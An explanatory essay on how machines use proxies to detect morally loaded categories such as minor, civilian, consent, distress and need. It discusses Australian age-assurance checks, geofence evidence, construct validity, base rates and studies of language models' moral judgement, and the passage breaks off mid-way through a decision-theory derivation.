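# How machines detect moral categories such as civilian, minor, consent and distress, and where the proxies fail

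## From a moral category to a machine decision

Many legal and ethical duties depend on a person's category. Soldiers may not attack civilians, a business may owe a child protections that it does not owe an adult, and a hospital with one free bed should give it to the patient who needs it most. Software increasingly does some of this sorting, but it cannot observe the category directly. It uses data from sensors or databases, such as a face, a phone's location, a click or a pulse. A proxy is a detectable feature, or a score built from several such features, that a system uses in place of the category.

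Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, illustrates one way this goes wrong with a 14-year-old called Jackie, who had joined a popular platform at 13. The platform had Jackie's correct age on file but still sent Jackie a link to an age check shortly before the law took effect. A facial age estimation system put Jackie at 16, and Jackie kept the account.

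So the platform already had the right answer but let a wrong estimate override it. Such errors are fairly common. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), funded by the Australian government, six providers' systems passed 59% of 14-year-olds as 16 or over. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, Bloomberg has since reported that the government plans to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube over alleged non-compliance.

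### The chain from category to action

Seven steps lead from the idea of a child too young for social media to the decision about Jackie's account. The same steps occur whenever a machine applies a moral category.

1. The category is the class that matters morally or legally, here a child too young to hold an account.
2. The definition states what membership consists in. Australia's parliament could have tried to define immaturity, and it chose an age, 16.
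3. The features are what the system takes in. In the Australian trial most vendors started from a selfie, and their models analysed traits such as skin texture and bone structure.
4. The training labels are the answers that developers attach to past examples so that a model can learn from them, in this case an age for each photograph. They can be scarce and wrong. Industry and academic experts told the authors of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) that the existing sets of children's faces cover tens or at most hundreds of children, and that they doubted the age labels in some public datasets.
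5. The score is the number that comes out. Jackie's was 16.
6. The threshold is the score at which the system acts as if the category applies.
7. The action is what then happens to the person: the platform closes the account, leaves it open or asks for a passport.

Operationalizing a category means choosing the features, labels and threshold that let a system compute it. The term comes from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists tend to conflate a concept with its operationalization, and that many of the harms discussed in the literature on unfair algorithms come from mismatches between the two.

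Different people control different steps, which makes mismatches easy to overlook. Parliament wrote the definition, a vendor picks the features and labels, and the platform usually sets the threshold and decides on the action. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that some businesses using these tools were unsure how to set a threshold that matched the risk they would accept. Some systems also returned only a yes or no by default, so the businesses acting on the result did not see how certain the estimate was.

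A system can also abstain, giving no verdict and passing the case to another check. The trial report gives the example of a service for over-18s that accepts anyone estimated at 21 or more, refuses anyone estimated at under 15, and asks everyone in between for further proof. The middle band is meant for borderline results, such as an estimate of exactly 16 when the limit is 16.

### What makes a category morally loaded

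A category is morally loaded when applying it to a person changes what others may do to that person or what others owe them. A program that tells oaks from beeches also has categories, features and thresholds, and its mistakes may inconvenience a forester, but its categories are not morally loaded.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described the mechanism in 1951 with an invented tribe, a story that Brożek's *On tû-tû* retells and criticises. A member of the tribe who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû". Anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification and is unfit for combat and for hunting. The word links these three facts to the three consequences through six rules, three for when someone becomes tû-tû and three for what follows. Without it the tribe would need nine rules, one for each pairing of fact and consequence. In general, for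 *m* facts and *n* consequences, such a word reduces the number of rules from *m* × *n* to *m* + *n*. Ross thought that "ownership" similarly links purchase, inheritance and other ways of acquiring a thing to the rights to use it, sell it or give it away.

Ross concluded that such words refer to nothing at all. Brożek replies that the same argument would strip "food" of its reference as soon as the tribe adopted a rule that food must be shared, which seems right. Ross's structural point still holds. Brożek also thinks these concepts do more than shorten the rules. Suppose somebody kills a beast that is not a totem animal but is the chief's only source of meat. No rule on the list fits, yet the elders would probably order purification, because they can see that the case resembles the ones the concept already covers. A program that checked only the three listed facts would not order it.

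In war, too, a single category carries several consequences. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), combatants have a right to take part in hostilities, and an enemy may not punish them merely for having fought. Civilians have no such right and may be punished for fighting, but they have a right to be respected. One wrong label can therefore apply all of a category's consequences to a person at once.

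### What makes each category true

A classifier might output civilian, minor, consent, distress or need as a label, but these categories depend on quite different kinds of facts, so what a sensor can detect differs between them.

Being a minor depends on a date of birth, which most countries record. A camera can capture only a person's appearance, which changes gradually, at a different pace for each person, and not visibly on a sixteenth birthday. A system can look up the date instead, provided that the record is accurate and belongs to the person at the screen, but often it has only what the user typed. eSafety gives the example of Jessie, who signed up at 12 with a false age of 14. Two years later, the platform correctly adds two years to the false age and treats Jessie as 16, although Jessie is 14.

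Consent is an act in which one person permits another to do something. A machine can very accurately record the outward part of it, such as a click, a signature or a spoken yes. But the record doesn't show whether the person understood what they were permitting and was free to refuse. It may also miss a later change of mind if the person expressed it somewhere else. Detecting consent can also depend on knowing someone's age. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes that a developer who wants to train an age estimator on the face of a child under 13 needs consent from a parent or guardian. To know whether a click counts as consent, the developer must first know the age of the person who clicked, which is what the estimator is meant to find out.

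The law defines a civilian by what a person is not. According to *Civilian person*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, a civilian in a war between states is anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising of inhabitants against an invader. In a civil war, civilians are those who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organized armed group. A sensor therefore has no positive mark of a civilian to detect. A drone can register a uniform, a rifle or a heat signature, which are evidence of membership but don't prove it, since fighters take uniforms off and farmers own rifles. Conduct matters as well, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Conduct is easier to see than membership, but the ICRC's guidance ranked the question of which acts count as direct participation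 among the most difficult unresolved issues in the law of war.

Distress is an inner state, so there is no register to consult, even in principle. Instruments can detect only signs that tend to accompany it, such as a fast pulse, a tight voice, a frown or a message that reads as desperate. Running for a bus also raises the pulse, and some people in great distress write calm messages. Jacobs and Wallach describe how social scientists infer things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, from observable properties that they have reason to think are related, and then test those reasons. Distress calls for the same approach. It has one advantage over socioeconomic status, since somebody can ask the person about it, but the answer is still only evidence, and people have motives to hide or exaggerate distress.

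Need, at least in the sense that matters for allocating scarce help, depends on what the help would achieve. Two patients may be equally ill even though only one would recover with treatment. Judging need therefore means comparing a patient's future with treatment to their future without it, and at most one of these will happen. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ground(less) Truth* how this limits training data. A hospital's records show how each patient fared under the treatment the doctors chose, but not how the same patient would have fared under another. Even a perfect scan of the patient today would not supply the missing outcome. Estimating it requires comparing patients, ideally in randomized trials, and making assumptions about how alike they are.

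### Two kinds of error

Suppose 100 people have accounts on a platform and 20 of them are under 16. A system checks all 100 and flags those it classifies as under 16.

| | Flagged as under 16 | Passed as 16 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really under 16 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really 16 or over | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags as belonging to the category, and a false negative is a case that belongs but that the system misses. In this example, the false positives are the 10 older users flagged as children, and the false negatives are the 5 children passed as old enough. The base rate is the share of the examined population that belongs to the category, which is 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to it, which is 15 of 25, or 60%. The system classifies 85 of the 100 people correctly, but a system that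 flagged nobody would still classify 80 correctly.

In this example, the system flags anyone whose estimated age is below the threshold. Raising the threshold from 16 to 19 will probably catch some of the 5 children the system missed, but it will also flag some of the 70 older users it had passed. With the same model and the same faces, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

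People who test age checks usually treat being old enough as the positive result. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a report for the UK's data protection regulator, a false positive is therefore a child whom the system passes as over the threshold. On that convention, the table contains 5 false positives and 10 false negatives, and precision becomes 70 of 75, or 93%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure for the same system that a parents' group truthfully criticizes for 60% precision, so it is safer to say in words who has been mistaken for what. The report calls the common practice of stating only the false positive rate inadequate. It recommends also giving precision and the true positive rate, which is the share of people over the threshold whom the system correctly detects.

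The two errors are seldom equally harmful. A 17-year-old whom a platform mistakes for a child loses an account until they provide other proof of age. If an attacker mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the civilian may die, which can't be reversed. The opposite mistake can also be deadly, since a combatant who is spared may go on to kill someone. The ICRC explains that, under the law of war, a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. This is a presumption rule, a legal rule that settles which label applies when there is doubt. It makes mistaking civilians for combatants rarer, but mistaking combatants for civilians more common. The rule doesn't specify a probability, so anyone who builds a machine to follow it has to decide how much doubt is enough.

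It also matters who faces the consequences. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*, Australian children and their parents face no penalty for breaking the age limit, while platforms may face one if they fail to take reasonable steps. But a platform also loses a user each time it closes an account. At least one platform told eSafety that it had invited self-declared under-16s to take an age check to avoid blocking people who had entered the wrong age. The regulator found no sign that wrongful blocking was widespread, and thought it obvious that many children would try the check. The platform's stated concern was legitimate, but the policy also let it keep more of its users.

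### Noisy readings and readings of something else

A proxy can miss its category because it reads the right thing badly, or because it reads a different thing. Jacobs and Wallach use height to illustrate the first fault. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th measurement with a ruler is

*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*,

where *εₙ* is the error on that occasion. As long as the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements closes in on *h*, and patience or a better ruler solves the problem. They contrast this with heights that people report on dating websites. Both sexes add a little there, and men do it more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles gives a very stable wrong answer.

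Their example of the second fault is how some American health systems choose patients for extra support. These systems predict what each patient's care will cost, on the assumption that cost stands for need. But cost reflects access to care as well as health. A sick person who cannot get to a doctor runs up small bills, and adding more years of billing data will only make the predictions of those small bills more accurate. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise costs while improving health.

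Faces fall in between. Age shapes them, so a face-based estimate measures roughly the right thing, and better cameras and more photographs of children should reduce the error. But part of the error comes from the person's own appearance, so a 14-year-old who looks 16 will tend to look 16 in the next photograph too. In another of eSafety's examples, a 15-year-old called Jo passes a face check. Jo's father reports the account and the platform orders a second check, but Jo chooses the face check again and passes.

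Allowing repeated attempts can make a check less reliable when the user needs to pass only once. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is to allow no more than five. If a child had a one-in-five chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 67% with five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% with ten. Real attempts with the same face are not independent, so these figures are probably too high for most children, but more attempts still raise the chance of passing.

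Ordinary accuracy tests expose noise well but are bad at catching a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues observe that researchers usually score a model against the labels already in the dataset. A model trained and tested on cost can therefore score very well while ranking patients badly by need. To detect this, researchers have to measure the patients' health separately and compare it with the predictions.

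## Whether descriptive features can capture a moral category at all

Replacing a proxy that measures the wrong thing with better features, such as patients' health instead of their bills, can fully succeed only if some set of features picks out the category. Some moral philosophers doubt that any set does this for words that express a value.

### Thick concepts and legal statuses

Philosophers call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin, because we can use them to evaluate a thing without saying much about what it is like. "Cruel", "courageous" and "tactful" are thick. Vayrynen (2016) explains in *Thick Ethical Concepts* that applying them involves both evaluation and substantial non-evaluative description. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it and also indicates roughly what is wrong with it.

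The simplest analysis splits such a word into two parts. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, gives "tactful" as the example:

*x* is tactful if and only if *x* is *T*, and *x* is good in virtue of being *T*,

where *T* is a purely non-evaluative description. If *T* did all the sorting, a developer could build a detector for *T* and leave the evaluating to people.

Not all the categories that machines try to detect are thick. "Minor" is a legal status, and someone who thinks an age limit of 16 is absurd can still apply it correctly. "Civilian" is mostly a legal status too, though deciding which acts count as direct participation in hostilities takes judgement. Distress is a psychological state that gives others a reason to help, but an observer can establish that someone is frightened without praising or blaming anyone. The outward act of consent is descriptive, but deciding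 how much pressure makes consent worthless is partly evaluative. Need is also partly evaluative, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as benefits. The thickest words are probably those that content moderators use, such as "abusive" and "degrading".

Vayrynen has argued that the evaluation conveyed by words like "lewd" isn't part of their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains the idea this way. If the people who use "lewd" are mostly those who disapprove of sexually explicit things, then using the word implies disapproval, even though the word itself may mean only "sexually explicit". A classifier could then identify lewd images without any moral criteria. This account is plausible for "lewd" but less so for "abusive", which is hard to define in neutral terms.

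### McDowell's argument

John McDowell made the best-known case against separating the two parts in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He was arguing against philosophers who hold that the world contains no values, and that a competent speaker detects some ordinary feature and then adds an attitude to it. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates their view with another invented tribe, the Kumi. When the Kumi see that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is "gopa" and then glory in it. On this view, a machine could detect gopa acts without sharing the Kumi's attitude to them.

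McDowell's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If speakers always work like the Kumi, then behind every evaluative word there is a class of things that one can identify in neutral terms.
2. An outsider could then learn to apply the word to new cases by attending to that class alone, without understanding why the community admires or condemns its members.
3. For a word such as "courageous", it is doubtful that an outsider could do this.
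4. Evaluations do depend on the facts, in the sense that two cases cannot differ in value without also differing in some other way. Philosophers call this supervenience. But it doesn't follow that all courageous acts have something in common that a person could recognize in neutral terms.
5. So there may be no neutral pattern for the outsider to find. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless.

Croom defends the third step with an example. If courage were strength and determination in the face of conflict, a man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace would be showing courage, but he shows only determination. Adding that the act must not be foolish or derogatory puts the evaluation back into the description. Roberts makes a similar point about tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Even a rude interruption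 is tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder.

These examples show that the first descriptions people think of fail, but not that every description would. Roberts notes that McDowell doesn't claim to prove shapelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates a weak claim, that no descriptive pattern is part of the word's meaning, from a strong one, that the cases have no descriptive pattern at all. The weak claim needn't stop a developer, because a trained model might find a pattern that nobody could have worked out from the word's meaning. The strong claim would be an obstacle, but according to the encyclopedia, settling it would take more than theorizing about concepts.

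### The reply from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn a word from a limited number of examples and then classify new cases. They think this would be inexplicable if the examples had nothing in common for a learner to recognize.

What the members of a moral category have in common may be complicated. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives a schematic example of four games. The first two share a feature *F*₁, the second and third share *F*₂, and the third and fourth share *F*₃. No single feature is common to all four, but each has *F*₁, *F*₂ or *F*₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right actions had no natural feature in common, it would be incredible that people use the word "right" so consistently.

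Tsu defends McDowell's side. Eleanor Rosch's experiments on concept learning suggest that people rely on features that typical examples have but some others lack. Her subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. Consistent use of a word doesn't prove a common nature either, since people apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. And if the common pattern is enormously complex, it is unclear how people, whose minds are limited, could learn it.

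Rosch's result is a problem for the idea that every case in a category shares one feature. A developer doesn't need such a feature, because a computer can calculate how close a new case is to typical ones.

Suppose that 30 yes-or-no features were all that mattered to whether an act is cruel. There would be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations, and a table with a verdict for each would capture cruelty perfectly. A million labelled examples would fill less than 0.1% of that table. A learner that gets most of the remaining cases right must be using some regularity, so the argument from finite learning seems sound to that extent. But the regularity could be far too long to put into a statute or a set of instructions for annotators.

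A moral category could also depend on human reactions. McDowell, following Stanley Cavell, explained competence in applying such categories by people's shared sense of what is outrageous, funny or a rebuke. Tsu describes an adult in colourful costume who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognizes this as filial piety, while a stranger might watch the dance several times without seeing why. A system that could predict how insiders react might classify the dance correctly even if no list of movements were enough to identify it.

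A pattern may also be one that a sensor cannot read. "Born less than 16 years ago" is a very short pattern, but a camera cannot detect a date of birth.

### Rules with open edges

Legal statuses mostly avoid McDowell's problem, but they have a different one. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, writes that Hart thought rules have a core of clear applications and "a penumbra of uncertainty". Hart called this the open texture of law. It arises because whoever writes a rule cannot foresee everything that people will bring to the park. Thickness isn't the cause, since "vehicle" carries no praise or blame.

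More training data can't settle whether roller skates are vehicles if the law doesn't yet answer that question. An annotator who labels them "vehicle" is deciding an open legal question, and a model trained on that label will apply the decision as if it were established law. Legislators can reduce the number of borderline cases by setting a numerical threshold, as Australia did with its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. But the same law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps", so some of the uncertainty is now about which steps are reasonable.

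Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would stop patriots from mounting a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. An image classifier would correctly label the truck a vehicle with high confidence. Because the doubt is about the rule's purpose, a system that refers only low-confidence cases for human review would miss this one.

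Some disputes would continue even if everyone knew all the facts and had read the same rule. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, began with a disagreement over whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. Both sides agree on what "painted in oils" means, but they may not agree on what "work of art" means when they argue over whether the picture is one. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about what its proper use is. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to medical professionalism. Two rival camps both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor. Neither is wrong about the facts, but they give different weight to the same components of professionalism.

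Medical need is contested in this way if one doctor would treat the sickest patient first and another would treat the patient who would gain most. Averaging their labels may produce a ranking that neither would defend. If all the annotators share one of these views, they will agree closely, but their agreement mostly reflects who the developer hired. Delphi, an early model of moral judgement, learned from 1.75 million human judgements, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. The survey also describes a finding that language models expressed almost deterministic preferences on moral dilemmas where people's answers were more graded. Such a model will sound much surer on a contested question than the people it learned from.

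### What language models have learned

Language models let researchers test directly how far a moral concept can be learned from examples. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models 12 short moral scenarios from published research and asked them, among other things, which features mattered morally. They had 590 people compare the models' answers with each other and with answers from non-experts. Four of the six models beat the non-experts at identifying the relevant features. The best, GPT-4o, had an estimated advantage of 0.33 in log-odds, meaning raters would prefer its answer to a non-expert's about 58% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the non-experts, because the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers for each scenario.

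But published scenarios may have been in the training data, and their writers had already left out most irrelevant details. So the team wrote 12 new scenarios and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features in these.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a similar weakness in four models, which matched human judgements on 30 existing scenarios but not on slightly reworded ones. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. However, the four included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

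Newer studies are more favourable. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 scenarios and added three kinds of noise: unrelated stories, irrelevant details and old chat logs. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features with and without the noise, and measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The noise often changed the number of features listed, but the similarity score stayed above the threshold for every model. This is good evidence of stability, but a model that made the same mistake with and without the noise would also pass. The team also favoured scenarios that scored highest on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, so the wording may have made the relevant features easier to spot.

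*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared 11 models with people on 500 cases and found that the models captured most of the considerations people raised. The researchers then examined the 100 cases where people seemed to have raised the most considerations that the models missed. Even in those cases, they counted 5,748 instances of considerations that only a model raised and 2,542 that only people raised, or roughly five and two per model per case. Raising more considerations isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that models miss most of what matters.

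Scores can still depend on the language of the question. In one set of results in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in English and 0.13 in Hindi on a test of judgements about justice, where 1 is perfect. In a second set, it scored 0.87 in English and 0.93 in Hindi. A model with no grasp of justice in Hindi could hardly reach 0.93, so the low score probably reflects something about the test, such as how the model formatted its answers.

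These results suggest that recent models can apply many moral concepts to written cases they haven't seen, though less reliably than their best scores imply. That supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith on one point, since a finite set of examples is evidently enough to learn a great deal. It doesn't refute McDowell, because his outsider tries to learn "courageous" without engaging with anyone's admiration, whereas a language model learns from vast amounts of text in which people praise, blame and excuse each other. A fairer test would train a model only on neutral descriptions, show it a few hundred acts labelled courageous or not, and see how it sorted new ones.

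### Knowing the concept and knowing the facts

A written scenario usually gives the model the facts that matter. If the scenario includes the fact that an employee signed a form because her manager had threatened to fire her, a model that can reason about consent will treat the signature as weak evidence of it. A system that processes real forms has only the signature as input, so it can't take the threat into account.

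Let *w* be everything that is true of a case, *C*(*w*) the correct label and *s*(*w*) what the system records. Supervenience guarantees that two cases with the same *w* have the same label, but two cases with only the same *s*(*w*) need not. Suppose that 100 signed forms look identical to the system, and that 10 of the people signed under threat. The system makes the fewest errors by treating all 100 as consenting, and it is then wrong about 10 of them. In general, if a share *p* of the cases with the same *s*(*w*) belongs to the category, no classifier that relies on *s*(*w*) can have an expected error rate among them below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

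Another source of information, such as a private conversation with the person who signed, can lower that limit, but a better grasp of consent doesn't. Language models may be quite good at working out what to ask. In a study by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, people judged four of the six models better than non-experts at identifying further information that might matter in the published scenarios. But a classifier that returns only a score can't ask the employee whether she felt free to refuse, so somebody has to design a process in which a person or another system does.

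## Testing a proxy: validity, base rates and thresholds

Before anyone acts on a classifier's score, somebody should check how well the score tracks the category. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach adapt this idea from the social sciences to computational systems. They consider reliability alongside seven kinds of validity, and treat validity as a matter of degree that takes argument to establish.

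A phone's location is a convenient proxy to test because it stands for a simple fact, the location of its owner. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about a bank robbery in Virginia, Justice Elena Kagan wrote of a phone's movements as "meaning his own", that is, the owner's. The police had obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data about phones within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the robbery. Google found 19 users, whom the police narrowed to nine and then to three. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, and a grand jury charged him.

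### Putting a phone through the tests

A measurement is reliable if similar inputs yield similar outputs, and in particular if repeated measurements agree when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score, which a model computed from his students' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. One could test the reliability of a phone's location readings by leaving it on a desk and comparing them. Google's Location History service logged a position about every two minutes and could place a phone within 20 metres. Cell tower records place it only within a sector of roughly 0.3 to 10 square kilometres, but such a coarse reading can still be reliable if it stays the same all day while the phone sits there.

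Face validity means that the measurements look plausible. For example, a location track looks plausible if it follows roads by day and stays at one address overnight. According to ABC15's *Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest*, Jorge Molina spent six days in jail in Arizona on suspicion of murder after Google's data placed his account at the scene. Molina says he later learned that the data showed him in two places that night, because his account was logged in on his own phone and on somebody else's. Nobody can be in two places at once, so a quick look at the full record should have raised doubts. The police also had video of a car like Molina's, though they couldn't read its licence plate. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues* quotes an officer who wouldn't say after the release whether Molina was the wrong man.

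A measure has content validity to the extent that it covers everything relevant to the concept and nothing else, and combines the parts correctly. Locating a person by phone depends on both the phone's position and whether the person was carrying it, but the location record doesn't show who was carrying the phone. The Court cites a figure of 91% smartphone ownership among Americans, so a headcount based on smartphones misses about one person in eleven before any other error. In Molina's case, the measure also combined the parts incorrectly, because one account didn't correspond to one person with one device.

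To test convergent validity, researchers compare their measurements with trusted measurements of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures creates a false sense of security. A Wi-Fi reading that agrees with a GPS reading confirms only where the phone was. A receipt, a camera or a witness is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who was carrying the phone. Molina's friends and family showed the police text messages and Uber receipts that put him elsewhere.

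A measure lacks discriminant validity if it also picks up something it shouldn't. The number of active phones in a neighbourhood depends on how many people are there, but also on electricity, batteries and network coverage, so a power cut can lower the count even if nobody has left. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* cites two intelligence sources who said that the Israeli army used phone activity to mark neighbourhoods as cleared of residents, and bombed them although it knew that many of the houses were full of civilians.

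Predictive validity means that the measurements predict related facts that nobody used to build them. For example, a phone's location should predict where its owner buys lunch with a bank card. This differs from the usual test in machine learning, which checks predictions of the same variable on new data. A model could pass that test by predicting a phone's next position very well, even if the owner had left the phone in a taxi. Hypothesis validity means that the measurements support what researchers already believe about the concept, for instance that most people sleep at home and that city centres fill up on weekday mornings. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between the two kinds of validity isn't always clear. Phone data would probably do well on both, but these tests mostly check how well the data works for crowds, and they could easily miss a single phone carried by someone other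 than its owner.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the measurements. Some schools began teaching to the test when scores like Clifford's affected teachers' jobs. If phones become standard evidence of presence, careful burglars will leave theirs at home, and the proxy will work less well for the people the police most want to find.

It was reasonable for Kagan to equate a phone with its owner, because the question before the Court was whether obtaining the data counted as a search. Records that usually match their owners' movements reveal a great deal about those people, even if the records are sometimes wrong. But to justify an arrest, the record has to be right about one person on one night.

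### Defining the concept before measuring it

Some disputes about a proxy are really about the definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish four levels: the background concept, with all its meanings; the systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things people can observe; the instruments; and the measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument.

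The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by counting certain patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal. A disabled critic might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". The critic needs no technical training to make that objection, and a better classifier for the listed patterns wouldn't answer it. If a bug leaves a listed pattern out of the total, the fault is in the instrument, and the definition may be fine. Likewise, a lawyer can dispute whether a 150-metre geofence is a sensible definition of "near the bank" without knowing how GPS works.

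*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) criticizes researchers who convert documents into embeddings (lists of numbers) and then call the distance between two of them "novelty" or "creativity". Part of the argument is mathematical. Let *c* be the concept of interest, such as how grateful a writer is, and let *z* be a nuisance, such as the topic. Suppose the two are independent, both follow the standard normal distribution, and a model learns only from unlabelled text. The mixture (*c* + *z*)/√2 has the same distribution as *c*, and a model built on such mixtures can assign every text the same probability as a model built on *c* and *z* themselves. The text alone therefore can't show which model has isolated gratitude. Labels can distinguish the two models, provided they measure gratitude itself.

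They also tested a gratitude score on a dataset of comments with emotion labels. Features that they classed as topic and style accounted for 78% of the variation in the score, and they took this as a sign that the score could mostly be predicted from features unrelated to gratitude. But the topic features came from word frequencies, and the highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!". The word "thanks" is evidence of gratitude, so the 78% probably overstates the problem. The classifier failed more clearly when it counted a sarcastic "thank you" to somebody ungrateful as gratitude.

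The same team examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven fully documented reliability, one fully established convergent validity, and none fully established discriminant validity. The count covers only what the papers reported, so some researchers may have run checks they didn't publish. Even so, it suggests that researchers in this field check whether a measure is stable far more often than whether it measures something else.

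### When the labels are proxies too

Wallach and colleagues argue that accuracy on labelled data, which developers often cite to defend a classifier, tests only one very narrow kind of validity. If 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no test set are wrong, a model that is always right about the category scores 90%. The test ranks it below a worse model that reproduces every label, mistakes included, and scores 100%.

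If a model disagrees with the labels in a share *d* of cases, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong, the model's true error rate can lie anywhere from |*d* − *e*| to *d* + *e*. If 10% of the labels are wrong, for example, a model that scores 95% accuracy against them could be wrong about the category in as few as 5% of cases or as many as 15%. The true rate depends on how often the model disagrees with the wrong labels, which the test set can't show.

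The kind of label error matters as well as the amount. Annotators' random errors can average out, which may leave a model more accurate than its labels, but misconceptions that annotators share don't average out. Li and colleagues give the example of toxicity classifiers that correlate well with human labels partly because both the people and the models treat African American dialect as toxic.

Sometimes the label is accurate but records something other than the category of interest, as when medical bills serve as a label for medical need. In COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess defendants, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing two models trained on arrests wouldn't expose the problem.

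Measuring the category separately from the proxy would expose such errors, and a modest random sample is enough. If 400 carefully checked cases have an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

### Rare categories

Even a valid proxy with modest error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags. A system might examine one million people, of whom 2% belong to the category. If it detects 90% of those who belong and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly.

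| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belong to the category | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Do not belong | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27%, so nearly three of every four flagged people don't belong. The reason is that 5% of a very large group is more people than 90% of a small one. With base rate *b*, detection rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

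precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A developer who tested this system on equal numbers of members and non-members would find a precision of 95%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision would be under 2%. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate of 2%, the developer would have to cut the wrong flags from 49,000 to 2,000 by lowering the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

Geofences have the same problem when the police use presence as a proxy for guilt. If exactly one of the 19 users near the Virginia bank was the robber, presence alone had a precision of about 5%, however accurately Google located the phones. Searching a larger area adds mostly innocent people. According to Malwarebytes' *Supreme Court to decide whether geofence warrants are constitutional* (2026), Google successfully challenged a warrant for the location history of everyone in large parts of San Francisco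 over two and a half days.

Low precision can be acceptable if a flag leads only to a harmless second look. The example system narrows a million people down to 67,000 and keeps 90% of the people it is meant to find, but jailing all 67,000 would be indefensible.

### How sure is sure enough

Decision theory offers a way to match the required certainty to the stakes. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a person belongs to the category. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against someone who doesn't belong, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against someone who does. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is *p*C_FN. Acting is the cheaper option if

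(1 − *p*)C_FP < *p*C_FN.

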